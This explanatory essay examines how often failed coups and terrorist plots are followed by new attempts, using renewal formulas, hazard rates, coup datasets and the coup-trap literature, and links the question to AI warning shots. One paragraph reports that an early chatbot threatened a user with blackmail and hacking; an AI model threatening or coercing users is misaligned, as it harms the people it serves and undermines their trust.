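# How often failed coups and terrorist plots are followed by new attempts, and what this says about AI warning shots

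## What does it mean to ask how often a failed attempt is repeated?

Coups and terrorist plots often fail. Political scientists and criminologists have studied how often somebody tries again after a failure, and how often the new attempt succeeds. These are questions about base rates, meaning how often an outcome occurs across a defined class of cases, before anyone considers the details of a particular case. The class is hard to define for failed coups and plots, which causes much of the disagreement about the numbers.

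The best-known claim on the subject came from the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), the paramilitary organisation that fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland: "we only have to be lucky once. You will have to be lucky always" (quoted in McIntyre, 2024, *The Iron Lady and the IRA*). The IRA issued this statement on 12 October 1984, after its bomb exploded early that morning in the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was staying for her party's conference. Patrick Magee had hidden the bomb under a bath about a month earlier, with a long-delay timer. The blast killed five people and injured thirty-four. Thatcher was unhurt, though she would probably have died had she been in her bathroom.

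As arithmetic this is correct if the attempts never stop. Let p be the chance that any one attempt succeeds, and r the chance that another attempt follows a failure. The first attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability 1 − p it fails, and then with probability r the attackers are back where they began, with the same prospects as before. So if P is their chance of ever succeeding,

P = p + (1 − p) × r × P, which gives P = p / (1 − (1 − p) × r).

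Suppose p is 5%. If the attackers always try again (r = 1), P is 100%, which is the IRA's claim. If r is 0.9, P drops to about 34%. If r is 0.5, P is about 9.5%, not much higher than the 5% for a group that tries only once.

The odds of eventual success are the odds of success on a single attempt divided by 1 − r, the chance of giving up after a failure. At p = 5%, the odds on a single attempt are 1 to 19. If the chance of giving up is one in ten, the eventual odds are 10 to 19. If it is one in two, they are 2 to 19. Halving the chance that the attackers give up therefore helps them as much as doubling their odds on every attempt. Anyone who quotes the Brighton statement as a general truth about attackers and defenders is making a strong claim about r, usually without evidence.

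The formula also assumes that p stays fixed, which is doubtful because both attackers and the people guarding the target learn from failures. If the chance of success started at 5% and halved with each attempt, even attackers who never gave up would have less than a 10% chance of ever succeeding. If attackers learned faster than the guards, their chance of eventually succeeding would be higher than the formula implies.

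In the IRA's case, r turned out to be less than 1. The group went on attacking for years, but it had not killed a prime minister by 28 July 2005, when its leadership ordered all units to dump arms. The order is printed in *Irish Republican Army (IRA) Statement on the Ending of the Armed Campaign* (2005), held by CAIN, Ulster University's archive of the conflict. One group's history can't establish r for other groups, and it is an even worse guide if someone picked it because of how it ended.

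People who study the risks of AI have a practical reason to care about r. AI systems sometimes behave in ways that nobody intended. An early version of one leading chatbot, for example, threatened a user with blackmail and hacking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is unclear whether such instances foreshadow more harmful behaviour. Part of the debate is about warning shots, which are AI incidents, short of catastrophe, that show people a larger danger to come. If a failed harmful act by an AI system is likely to be the first of several, people who see one should expect more and may have some time to prepare, whereas a single incident is weaker evidence about the future if such acts are mostly one-offs. Coups and terrorism offer a long record of people who tried to take power or do great harm, failed, and then either tried again or did not, though how much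 of that record applies to AI is a separate question.

### What counts as an attempt, and as a failure

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) gives the standard definition of a coup attempt, which is an illegal, overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. The perpetrators need not be soldiers. In 1962 Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, launched a coup attempt that failed because he could not win enough support in the army. A definition limited to the military would miss this attempt, and Powell and Thyne point out that it would also bias the data towards successes, because it would leave out civilian plotters who fail to win over the army.

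Powell and Thyne count a coup as failed if the plotters do not hold power for at least seven days. The plotters who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in Moscow in August 1991 lasted three days, so their coup failed by this definition. Powell and Thyne concede that a week is somewhat arbitrary. They considered defining success by whether the plotters installed the government they wanted, but that requires knowing the plotters' aims, and coup leaders nearly always claim to be acting for democracy and freedom.

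The word "overt" matters most for measuring renewal because it leads Powell and Thyne to exclude coup plots that nobody acted on. A plot is a plan for a coup or an attack, whether or not anyone carried it out. In October 2000, for example, the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged coup plot, but the case is not in the data because nobody had moved to take power. Powell and Thyne have good reasons for excluding such cases, since the press misses many plots and governments have an incentive to invent or inflate them as an excuse for repression. But if officers in a country conspired every year and the police always arrested them before they left the barracks, data of this kind would show a renewal rate of zero.

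Terrorism researchers more often include plots, and then they need more categories. A foiled plot is one that the authorities or other people stopped before the attack. A failed attack is one that the perpetrators launched and that did not work. The distinction changes the numbers a great deal. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) lists 45 attacks in the EU in 2025, of which 22 were completed, 20 foiled and 3 failed. Take only the 25 that got as far as a launch, and 88% reached completion. Take all 45, and the figure is 49%. (Completion is also a weaker thing than success. The 22 completed attacks killed six people between them, and many were aimed at buildings or vehicles.)

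Either figure could serve as a rough p, as long as r uses the same unit. If p is the chance that a *plot* succeeds, r must be the chance that another plot follows a failed or foiled one. Combining a p for launched attacks with an r for plots overstates the chance of eventual success, because police will stop some of the later plots before they are launched. In *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism*, Hegghammer and Ketchley use the term "plot attrition" for the tendency of plots to derail through police intervention or other causes. Studying jihadism in Europe, they found that common research designs could give different results depending on whether the data included foiled plots.

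Researchers define failure differently. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), written by Martha Crenshaw, Erik Dahl and Margaret Wilson for START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, calls a plot failed when the plotters made a mechanical mistake or changed their minds, and foiled when somebody intervened. One plot can be both. It calls a plot successful if the perpetrators achieved the physical action they had planned, regardless of how many people died. The Brighton bomb would probably count as a success by that standard, because it went off where and when the IRA meant it to, but the IRA's own statement ("unlucky") treated it as a failure. Neither standard is wrong, but a renewal rate is calculated from a list of failures, and Brighton would be on that list under only one of them.

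Including foiled plots creates its own problem, because some of them might never have become attacks. In 12 of the 121 American plots that Crenshaw, Dahl and Wilson examined, the authorities knew about the plan from when the plotters first voiced it and let it continue until the last moment. Most of these involved undercover officers who had supplied inert weapons. It is hard to say how such a case should count towards p. The plotter was willing, but he could not have succeeded, and without the officers he might not have got that far.

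### Who has to try again

"Another attempt" can mean a new attempt by the same people, by the same organisation, or by anyone in the same place. The three rates are very different, and people easily confuse them.

Same-actor renewal is a new attempt by the same people. For example, police arrested Magee, the Brighton bomber, in Glasgow with other IRA members in June 1985, eight months after the Brighton attack. The Press' *Bomb plotters convicted* (1986) reports the prosecution's account that they planned to bomb hotels in 12 crowded seaside towns at the height of the holiday season. One bomb had already been planted in a hotel near Buckingham Palace and had to be defused. Magee did try again, but against holidaymakers rather than the cabinet. Whether that counts as a renewal of the *same* attempt depends on how broadly one describes the first.

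Same-group renewal is a new attempt by the same organisation, even if different people carry it out. On 7 February 1991, with Magee in prison, the IRA fired three mortars at 10 Downing Street while the cabinet was meeting. One exploded short of the cabinet room and two overshot, according to *IRA bombs 10 Downing Street* (Mac Eoin, 2002), an article in the republican newspaper *An Phoblacht*. The IRA said that it had begun planning the attack before John Major took over from Thatcher, whom Magee had tried to kill, so the organisation's project continued after he was imprisoned and she left office. The IRA's Brighton statement had emphasised the chances still to come. Major looked at the same series of attempts and judged the IRA on its past ones, saying that day that its record was "one of failure in every respect" (*Mr Major’s Comments on the IRA Mortar Attack*, 1991).

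Same-setting renewal is a new attempt by anyone in the same country or against the same kind of target. The 121 plots in the START study all came after the February 1993 World Trade Center bombing and targeted the United States, but two thirds involved only one person, and many of the plotters had no connection with each other. Coup data are mostly of this kind too. Powell and Thyne's codebook lists columns for country, date, outcome and source in the final data file, but none for who led the coup. Researchers can use the file to find out how often a country with a failed coup sees another attempt, but they need other sources to learn whether the same people led both.

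The same-setting rate can be high even if nobody ever tries twice. It may even be high if the first failure has no effect at all, provided attempts in that country come along regularly anyway. This hardly matters to a government worried about its survival, since a coup by new officers is as bad as one by the old ones. It matters a lot for the Brighton argument, because "we only have to be lucky once" refers to a single group that lasts from one attempt to the next.

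### Over how long

To be useful, a renewal rate has to be the share of failures followed by another attempt within a stated number of years. McIntyre repeats a description of the 1984 Brighton bombing as the most audacious attack on a British government since the Gunpowder Plot, which failed in 1605. If the setting is the British government and there is no time limit, Brighton counts as a renewal of that plot, 379 years later.

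The hazard accounts for time by measuring the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the hazard of a new attempt is a constant 10% a year. The chance of getting through one year without an attempt is 0.9, and the chance of getting through five years is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The renewal rate is therefore 41% over five years and, by the same calculation, 65% over ten. Two researchers could correctly report these different rates for the same country because they measured over different periods.

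A hazard can change over time, and a single renewal rate doesn't show how. The table compares the steady 10% with an invented case in which the hazard is 30% in the first year and then halves every year.

| Years since the failure | Renewal rate, steady 10% hazard | Renewal rate, hazard of 30% halving yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 5 | 41% | 48% |
| 10 | 65% | 49% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |

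The fading hazard looks more dangerous than the steady one at five years but less dangerous at ten. The difference also affects the formula for eventual success, where r has no time limit. Under a steady hazard, however small, r approaches 1 over time, and the IRA's arithmetic holds. Under the fading hazard, r levels off at about 0.49, so a 5% chance of success per attempt gives an eventual chance of not much more than 9%.

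Recent failures are a further problem because there has been little time for another attempt. A data set that closed at the end of 1984 would have listed Magee as a bomber who had not tried again, though he had had less than three months to do so. Statisticians call this censoring, which means that observation stops before the event has had time to happen. It can distort a rate badly. If 100 failures all carry the steady 10% hazard, and half are ten years old and half one year old, about 33 of the older fifty and 5 of the newer fifty will have led to another attempt by now. A simple count therefore gives 38%, which is neither the one-year rate nor the ten-year rate. The START data are exposed to this problem because they end in 2017 and the number of plots rose steeply after 2010.

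One remedy is to leave out every failure that has not yet had the full number of years, which avoids the bias but wastes data. Researchers usually estimate the hazard year by year instead. For each year after a failure, they divide the number of new attempts by the number of failures that are still under observation and have not yet led to one. They then subtract each yearly figure from one, multiply the results together, and subtract the product from one to get the chance of a new attempt over the whole period. In the example, this recovers the 65%.

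Chaining works only if the cases that drop out of view would have continued much like the ones that remain, and for same-actor renewal this often isn't true. Magee was in custody from June 1985 until 1999. Counting those fourteen years as time in which he chose not to plant a bomb would give a misleadingly low hazard for a bomber at liberty.

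## How often is a failed coup followed by another attempt in the same country?

About half of all coup attempts fail. Powell and Thyne listed 457 attempts from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 succeeded and 230 failed. By 3 October 2023 their list had grown to 492, with 245 successes and 247 failures, according to *By The Numbers*, a data feature by the American broadcaster Voice of America.

The total as of 2026 is probably around 500. Guinea-Bissau had a coup in 2025, and soldiers in Benin tried to overthrow their president that December. On 29 August 2026, Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger. They warned that larger updates in the following weeks would lead to "substantial revisions", so older totals may change too.

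Researchers agree much more closely on the number of successful coups than on the number of failed ones. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) compares its own list of military coups with five others. Four of the six lists cover 1950 to 2017, and their counts range from 207 to 235 for successes but from 202 to 320 for failures. The highest count of failures comes from the list described in *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015* (Marshall and Marshall, 2016), which treats a coup as successful only if the new leader governs for at least a month. Powell and Thyne require seven days, and Albrecht and colleagues require ten. A junta that collapsed after two weeks would therefore be a failure on Marshall and Marshall's list and a success on the other two.

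Datasets with similar totals can also disagree about which events to count. For the same years, Albrecht and colleagues list 477 attempts and Powell and Thyne list 475, but Albrecht and colleagues left out 34 of Powell and Thyne's events and included 37 others.

The largest list is the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, which also includes conspiracies. Its latest version has 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026, made up of 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is 54% without the conspiracies and 41% with them.

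These totals do not show whether the same people tried twice. *Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduced another global data set, Colpus, partly to fill this gap. Colpus records who the coup-makers were, what they wanted and how their leaders were connected to the ruling regime. It is therefore a better starting point for measuring same-actor renewal, but the figures below are all for same-setting renewal, where anyone in the country can make the next attempt.

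### A few countries account for many of the attempts

Ten countries account for 144 of the 491 coup attempts in a version of Powell and Thyne's list that runs to 2023. Bolivia had 23 and Argentina had 20, while Mexico had none.

Between 1950 and 1984, Bolivia's coup attempts came less than two years apart on average. The country then had none for at least three decades. In 1980, the rate at which its failed coups were followed by new attempts would have looked extremely high, and anyone who used that rate to predict what happened after 1984 would have been badly wrong.

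Venezuela had 13 attempts and no successes. If each attempt had had an even chance, the chance of 13 straight failures would have been about 1 in 8,000. The run is therefore unlikely to be luck, even though it could have occurred in any of more than 90 countries. So the worldwide success rate of one half is a poor estimate of p for some countries. A high r also isn't enough to bring success, since at least 12 of Venezuela's 13 failures were followed by another attempt.

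### How many failures had a successor

Nobody appears to have published a table of how often a failed coup is followed by another attempt in the same country within, say, one, five or ten years. But the published totals set a lower limit on how often another attempt follows at any later date.

Powell and Thyne's dataset lists 457 coup attempts in 94 countries through the end of 2010. Each country had one last attempt in that period, so 94 attempts were not followed by another and the other 363 (79%) were. The totals don't show how many of those 94 failed. If all 94 did, 136 of the 230 failed attempts (59%) were followed by another, so the true share is between 59% and 100%. It would be about 79% if failures were as likely as successes to be a country's last attempt.

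VOA's country figures give a tighter lower limit for Africa. They list 220 coup attempts, 111 of them failed, across 45 countries. In six of those countries every attempt succeeded, so at most 39 failures were the last attempt in their country. At least 72 of the 111 failures (65%) were therefore followed by another attempt by October 2023.

Better-known figures of this kind come from Atlan's *What 66 Years of Data Tells Us*, a company blog post written just after the failed Turkish coup of July 2016. Using Powell and Thyne's data, Atlan calculated that 80.0% of countries with one coup attempt had a second, and 86.8% of those with five had a sixth. These are percentages of countries rather than of failed coups, and the attempts include successful coups. The figures also have no time limit, so Turkey's sixth attempt, 36 years after its fifth, counts as much as one made a month later would.

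Calculating how often a failed coup is followed by another attempt within a set period requires the dates of both events. Marshall's *Coups d'Etat in Africa, 1946-2004* gives these dates. Its entries for Benin are far too few to give a general rate, but they show how to calculate one.

| Failed attempt in Benin | Next attempt | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| October 1975 | January 1977 | 1 year 3 months |
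| January 1977 | March 1988 | 11 years 2 months |
| March 1988 | May 1992 | About 4 years |
| May 1992 | November 1995 | 3 years 6 months |
| November 1995 | None by the end of 2004 | More than 9 years |

None of the five failed coups was followed by another attempt within one year, but three were followed by one within five years. The ten-year figure is three of four, because it excludes the 1995 failure, which happened less than ten years before the list ended.

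Even this small count depends on which list is used. French-led mercenaries carried out the January 1977 attack, and Powell and Thyne exclude events in which foreigners were the main actors. Without that attack, the next attempt after the 1975 failure comes more than twelve years later, and the five-year count drops to two out of four. By VOA's figures, Powell and Thyne list eight attempts in Benin up to 2023, six of them successful. That leaves two failures, compared with five by 2004 in Marshall's list.

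Recent African cases also suggest a high rate. Four countries had failed attempts between 2020 and 2022: Niger, Sudan, Guinea-Bissau and São Tomé and Príncipe. At least three of them had another attempt within four years, and all three have since had a successful coup. The quickest was in Sudan, where an attempt failed in September 2021 and a coup removed the prime minister, Abdalla Hamdok, on 25 October. But four cases is a small sample, and coups were unusually common in Africa in those years, so these cases are a poor guide to the rate elsewhere.

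For comparison, countries have averaged roughly one coup attempt every 25 years since 1950. A country with a constant 4% chance of an attempt each year would have an 18% chance of at least one within five years and a 34% chance within ten. The rates in Benin and in the recent African cases are well above those. This could be because one coup leads to another or because these countries were prone to coups all along, and it isn't possible to tell which from a renewal rate.

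There is less evidence on how often the next attempt succeeds. Atlan found no correlation between how many attempts a country had had and how often they succeeded, which suggests that the next attempt succeeds about half the time, as coups usually do. But Albrecht and colleagues found that officers who were already part of the political elite succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts, compared with 29% for officers outside it. Who leads the next attempt therefore probably matters more than how many have failed before. Success rates also vary by period. In Africa, 36% of attempts succeeded in the 2000s, compared with 64% between 2020 and October 2023.

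### A forecast for Turkey

Turkey is a useful case because two researchers published a forecast soon after a failed coup. On 15 July 2016 part of the Turkish armed forces tried to seize power, and the attempt collapsed within a day. In January 2017 Ward and Beger (2017) estimated in *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?* that Turkey had a 10% chance of another attempt that year, combining a 4% chance of a successful coup with a 6% chance of a failed one. Burundi had the highest estimate of the 161 countries they covered, at 12%.

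Ward and Beger looked for patterns in coup attempts since 1960, using Powell and Thyne's data. Their inputs included how long the leader had been in power, the type of government, economic growth and infant mortality. Turkey might have had a high forecast even without the failed coup, so the 10% doesn't measure how much the coup changed Turkey's risk. When Ward and Beger tested their method on earlier data, it ranked Turkey 11th in the world for a failed coup in 2016, before that year's attempt.

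Turkey had no coup attempt in 2017, and none appears to have followed since. One year without an attempt is very little evidence against a 10% forecast, because that was by far the most likely outcome. The longer period without one is also weak evidence. If the risk had stayed at 10% a year, Turkey would still have had about a 35% chance of no attempts from the start of 2017 to the end of 2026.

Other evidence also suggests that 10% was too high. Ward and Beger expected about five attempts worldwide in 2017 and warned that this was probably an overestimate. Their models relied heavily on data from years with five to ten attempts worldwide, but the average since 2001 had been two to four a year.

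Atlan's blog post gave a much more alarming impression of Turkey. It reported that 81.8% of countries with six coup attempts had gone on to a seventh, and concluded that another coup in Turkey would not be surprising. This is consistent with a 10% annual risk, because at a steady 10% a year the chance of another attempt passes 80% in the sixteenth year. But the 10% was the relevant figure for deciding how worried to be about 2017.

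### Plots that nobody discovered, and plots that governments invented

All of these rates depend on researchers knowing what happened. They nearly always know about successful coups, because the country has a new leader. Failures are easier to miss, and some plots leave no public trace because the officers give up before anyone finds out.

Powell and Thyne started from 14 earlier data sets and rejected 167 of the events in them, mostly plots and rumours, because nobody had openly moved against the leader. Adding these events to the 230 failures would raise the number of failures by almost three quarters, and would still leave out plots that nobody reported.

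The Cline Center's revisions suggest that its lists miss conspiracies most often and successful coups least often. The Cline Center (2020) listed 943 events up to 2019. The Cline Center reported 1,000 events in a later version, which ran to 2023, including 443 successful coups, 352 failed attempts and 205 conspiracies. The current version has 7% more successes than that one, 16% more failed attempts and 37% more conspiracies. It covers roughly two more years, but coups are rare enough that most of the 161 additional events are probably older ones that the researchers had missed or left out. Marshall and Marshall are similarly confident that their own list of successes is comprehensive, call their coverage of failed attempts good, and consider their coverage of plots more questionable.

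Missing events can make the renewal rate too high or too low. If a country has failed coups in 2000 and 2003 and researchers miss the second, the first appears to have had no successor and the rate comes out too low. If they miss the first instead, a failure that did have a successor drops out of the calculation, which also lowers the rate. But missing a failure that had no successor raises the rate, and this may well happen in countries where attempts are rare and foreign reporters seldom visit.

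Powell and Thyne checked for this kind of bias. They could find no evidence for 171 events that earlier scholars had listed, and they tested whether these events were concentrated in particular regions or years. The share of unconfirmed events was highest in the regions that Western media cover least, but the differences were not statistically significant. This is only partly reassuring, because the test could not detect coups that nobody had recorded.

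Plots that governments invent to justify repression are a separate problem. An invented plot may be especially useful to a ruler who has just survived a real coup attempt, because he is already looking for people to purge and the public has reason to believe him. If so, invented plots would be most common just after failed coups, the period that matters most here, and a data set that included them would overstate the renewal rate in that period.

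Powell and Thyne count only overt attempts, which removes most of these cases, but a government can stage an attempt as well as allege one. The coup appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017) re-examines the failed coups that Powell and Thyne recorded in dictatorships between 1970 and 2006. It marks an attempt as staged if the ruler is the only source of evidence for it and his opponents have accused him of orchestrating it. The second condition sensibly avoids treating every poorly documented coup as fake, but it works badly in the most repressive countries, where opponents may be unable to accuse the ruler publicly and a staged attempt could therefore pass as real.

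Sources sometimes disagree about whether there was a second attempt at all. In Congo-Brazzaville, the army removed President Massamba-Débat on 3 August 1968 and reinstated him a day later. Fighting broke out at the end of the month, and by 4 September he was out of office. Powell and Thyne record two coup events, on 3 and 30 August, which makes the second a renewal after 27 days. The appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* treats them as a single event, which would mean there was no renewal.

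## Does one coup attempt cause the next, or are some countries simply prone to them?

Suppose that, in a group of 100 countries, 20 have a 20% risk of a coup attempt every year, 80 have a 1% risk, and no attempt affects the chance of another. In an average year, the high-risk countries have 4 attempts and the low-risk countries have 0.8, so about five in six of the countries with an attempt this year are high-risk. The countries with an attempt this year have an average risk of about 17% next year, compared with about 4% for the countries without one.

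The attempts in this example cluster because some countries are more prone to coups from the start, which is called heterogeneity. The rival explanation is state dependence, where one attempt itself raises the chance of the next. Someone who saw only the list of attempts might wrongly infer state dependence, because they would find that the risk of an attempt was four times as high after a recent one.

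State dependence can produce the same figures. Suppose instead that the hundred countries are identical. Each has a 4% risk of a coup attempt in a normal year, and an attempt raises that country's risk to 17% for the following year only. There would again be just under five attempts a year.

The difference matters for lowering next year's risk, but not for predicting it. Preventing an attempt this year lowers next year's risk only if one attempt makes another more likely, in which case the risk stays at 4% instead of rising to 17%. If some countries are simply more prone to coups, preventing this year's attempt wouldn't change next year's risk.

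The term "coup trap" does not distinguish between these two explanations. In its narrow sense, it means only that a country that has had a coup is more likely to have another, especially soon afterwards. *The Coup Trap* (Brosio, 2025) gives a fuller version that includes both explanations: lasting features such as a weak economy keep some states at high risk, and each coup then raises the risk further.

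### Telling the two apart

The two invented worlds look the same in the year after an attempt, but they diverge if the country then stays quiet.

| Quiet years since the last attempt | Risk next year if countries differ and attempts have no effect | Risk next year if countries are identical and an attempt raises the risk for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 17% |
| 1 | 16% | 4% |
| 5 | 13% | 4% |
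| 10 | 8% | 4% |
| 20 | 2% | 4% |

In the middle column, each country's risk stays constant. The average falls because high-risk countries soon have another attempt and leave the group that hasn't had one. Fixed differences between countries can therefore make the average risk fall over the years, much as it would if one attempt raised the risk of another and that effect slowly faded.

Repetition rates can mislead in the same way. In the world where countries differ, about 34 of the hundred countries would have at least one attempt over twenty years, 20 would have at least two, and 16 would have at least three. So just under 60% of the countries with one attempt would have a second, and 80% of those with a second would have a third, even though no attempt had caused another.

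Real figures show a similar rise. Atlan's percentages, for example, were higher after five attempts than after one. In Africa, roughly seven in ten countries with one successful coup have had a second, according to *The Coup Costs More Than the Corruption It Claims to Fix*, an African Arguments article based on 222 successful and failed coups between 1960 and 2024. The share that have another is higher still after a second coup, and the median wait gets shorter each time. The article concludes that coups "compound on each other", which may be true, but these figures can't establish it. Waits would get shorter in the invented world too, because nearly all the countries that reached a third attempt would be high-risk ones, which average only five years between attempts.

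In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, the economist James Heckman (1981) illustrated the general problem by imagining people drawing balls from urns, where a red ball means that the event happens. In one version, the urns hold different mixes of red and black, and everyone puts each ball back after drawing it. Someone who has drawn many reds probably has a redder urn, so past draws predict future ones without affecting them. In another version, which illustrates state dependence, everyone starts with the same mix, but drawing a red ball adds more red balls to that person's urn.

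Heckman also described a version in which the urns start identical and somebody swaps some of the balls at random after every draw, whatever colour was drawn. An urn that happens to turn redder stays redder for a while. Recent draws predict the next one better than old draws do, although no draw has influenced another.

Galetovic and Sanhueza (2000), in *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters*, found that a recession in the previous year raises the probability of a coup attempt by 47% on average. A three-year recession might bring two attempts without the first having caused the second.

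Researchers usually account for fixed differences by giving each country its own baseline risk, called a country effect or fixed effect. The model then compares each country with itself at other times. In the invented world where countries differ, a high-risk country has a 20% risk whether or not it had an attempt last year, so the apparent effect of an attempt would disappear. Country effects don't account for conditions that come and go, such as recessions, so researchers have to measure those separately.

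How much this matters varies. In Heckman's data on married women's employment, having worked before did make women past their childbearing years more likely to work again, but methods that poorly accounted for differences between women greatly overstated the effect.

### What the main studies found

Londregan and Poole (1990), in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, studied 121 countries from 1950 to 1982. Poverty might bring on coups and coups might make countries poorer, so they modelled income and coups together to avoid misjudging either effect. They found that poor countries were much more likely to have their governments overthrown, and that a coup made further coups more likely even after they accounted for the two-way link with income.

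Londregan and Poole's model did not settle the question because it used region effects instead of country effects, which gave all the countries in a region the same baseline, however different they were. According to *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, a review of 42 studies by Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), a recent coup was a significant predictor in Londregan and Poole's models, while a history of coups at any time was not consistently significant. If lasting differences between countries were the whole explanation, older coups should also help predict new ones. The timing is therefore some evidence that one coup leads to another, though temporary conditions lasting a few years could also explain it.

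*Coup Traps*, a preliminary draft by Collier and Hoeffler (2005), made a stronger claim about Africa. Their data listed 145 plots that went no further, 109 failed attempts and 82 successful coups. They reasoned that every attempt must have started as a plot, so they counted all 336 events as plots, though they had complete economic data for only 254. They estimated the chance of a plot in each 73-day period, a fifth of a year. Their model included income, economic growth, the time since independence, the time since the last plot, and whether one ethnic group made up between 45% and 90% of the population.

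An average country in this model had a 2.17% risk of a plot in any 73-day period, or 10.4% a year. Doubling the time since the last plot cut the risk by 62.7%, while doubling income cut it by 14.3%. The average time since the last plot was almost nine years, so the 62.7% is roughly how much lower the risk was after seventeen years without a plot than after nine. In a model of this form, the risk hardly changes between the first month after a plot and the second, even though the time since the plot has doubled.

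Collier and Hoeffler analysed actual attempts and successful coups separately, and the time since the last event predicted both. The result therefore doesn't depend only on alleged plots, some of which governments invent. It also held when they switched to yearly data and tried three other statistical methods.

Collier and Hoeffler concluded that some African countries are highly coup-prone because they never get out of the dangerous period after a plot, and "not because of a fixed effect". Their results don't establish this, because none of the models they report includes country effects. Without these, the models can't distinguish a country that became dangerous because of a plot from one that was dangerous all along. In the invented world where attempts have no effect, the risk after seventeen quiet years is also less than half the risk after nine. They may be right about Africa, but showing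 it would require comparing each country with itself over time.

Gassebner and colleagues did make that comparison. They ran over three million regressions, covering 164 countries from 1952 to 2011, to see which of 66 factors stayed associated with coups whatever else was in the model. Researchers had proposed about a hundred causes of coups without agreeing on which to include, so a determined author could probably find some combination that supported a favoured theory. Gassebner and colleagues used monthly data because 14% of coups came in a year when the same country had already had one, and yearly data would hide that repetition.

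They called a factor robust if at least 90% of the distribution of its estimated effects across all the regressions was on one side of zero. The table shows this percentage for two measures of coup history.

| Measure | With region effects | With country effects |
|---|---|---|
| Any earlier coup | 99.7% | 67.8% |
| Months since the last coup | 98.0% | 87.9% |

In models with region effects, any earlier coup was one of the most robust predictors tested. It was associated with a monthly coup risk about 1.3 percentage points higher, before accounting for the time since the last coup. In models with country effects, it was no longer a robust predictor, and the average estimate was slightly negative.

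Gassebner and colleagues gave a technical explanation, that the measure hardly varies over time, though differences between countries are the more obvious one. A country's value changes once, from "no earlier coup" to "earlier coup", and never changes back. In countries that never had a coup, it doesn't change at all. Once each country has its own baseline, little variation is left to estimate an effect from.

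The comparison is also slightly biased against finding a coup trap, because the period before the first coup is counted as including that coup. Suppose a country has a steady 4% risk of a coup each year and its first coup comes in its second year of independence. Its record up to then is one coup in two years, or 50% a year, and afterwards it will average about 4%, so the coup seems to have made the country safer. Countries whose first coup came late bias the comparison in the other direction, but by less. The slightly negative average is therefore weak evidence against state dependence.

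The evidence for an effect of time since the last coup was stronger. Gassebner and colleagues entered the number of months, its square and its cube as separate terms so that the risk could follow a curve. With country effects included, none of the three terms was robust individually, but they still considered them jointly significant. The median p-value was 0.0000034, so in at least half the regressions a pattern this strong would almost never arise by chance. The average was 0.089, so in some of the others the pattern was weak or absent.

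This is the best evidence in these studies for state dependence, since fixed differences between countries can't explain it. Temporary conditions might still explain it, though. Government crises, civil war and weak property rights were all robust predictors in regressions with country effects, and all of them can last for years. No regression included more than a few such factors at once. Gassebner and colleagues also said their correlations did not establish causes.

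Other studies have mostly found that past coups predict new ones, but few of them show why. Of the 42 studies that Gassebner and colleagues reviewed, 12 included a measure of past coups, and nine of those found that past coups significantly raised the risk of another. Only two of the nine appear to have used country effects, one of them Kim's 2016 study of 148 countries. The link between past and new coups therefore doesn't always disappear when researchers add country effects.

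A more recent student project at the London School of Economics, *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, covered 150 countries from 1980 to 2024. It found that a coup in the past five years was associated with a predicted coup risk about 10 percentage points higher. This is useful for forecasting, but the association would look the same whether the earlier coup raised the risk or was only a sign that the risk was already high.

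Some researchers assume from the outset that past coups are a symptom of a country's vulnerability. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014) describes how Aaron Belkin and Evan Schofer measured this vulnerability by combining the strength of civil society, the legitimacy of the government and the country's history of coups. They treated short-term crises separately because they thought these affected when coups happened. In Gassebner and colleagues' summary, the combined measure strongly predicted coups, and a recent coup had no consistent additional effect. But the measure already includes past coups, which leaves less for a recent one to add, so this result doesn't rule out that one coup makes another more likely.

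### Whether the trap applies to failed coups

A study of the coup trap is only evidence about failed coups if it counts them. Gassebner and colleagues count any attempt as an earlier coup, and about half the attempts in their data failed. Collier and Hoeffler count failed attempts and even plots. But Londregan and Poole predicted the overthrow of governments, and African Arguments' figure of seven in ten refers to countries where one *successful* coup followed another.

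Collier and Hoeffler, like Gassebner and colleagues, pool failed coups with successful ones, so each estimate averages the effects of both and doesn't isolate the effect of failed coups. If a successful coup greatly raised the risk of another and a failed one slightly lowered it, the pooled result could still look like evidence of a coup trap.

The proposed mechanisms make this a real possibility. Collier and Hoeffler's explanation is lost legitimacy. They argue that the main barrier to a coup is the army's loyalty, since plotters can use the state's existing army and don't need money or an army of their own. A government can earn loyalty by winning an election or a civil war, or by lasting a long time. A government that has just taken power in a coup has done none of these. It also has to claim that its seizure of power was legitimate, and the next group of officers can use the same argument.

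This account is plausible for what follows a successful coup, but it doesn't fit Collier and Hoeffler's data very well, because about three quarters of the events they counted never put anyone in power. After a failed coup, the old government remains, with whatever legitimacy it had before. The attempt might show that the army was already disloyal, but then it is a symptom of the country's condition and not a cause of the next attempt.

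The other main mechanism is coordination. Officers who join a coup alone will fail, so each needs to believe that enough others will join. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, give a formal version in which a coup succeeds if the share of people taking part is at least as large as the strength of the regime. Nobody knows that strength exactly, and each person has only a rough private impression of it. Someone who joins gains b if the coup succeeds and loses k if it fails. If P is the chance of success, joining is worthwhile when

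P × b > (1 − P) × k, which means P > k / (b + k).

If failure would hurt an officer nine times as much as success would benefit him, he should join a coup only if he thinks its chance of success is above 90%. His estimate depends on how many others he expects to join, and they are making the same calculation about him. A small change in what everyone believes can therefore lead most of the army to join when nobody would have before.

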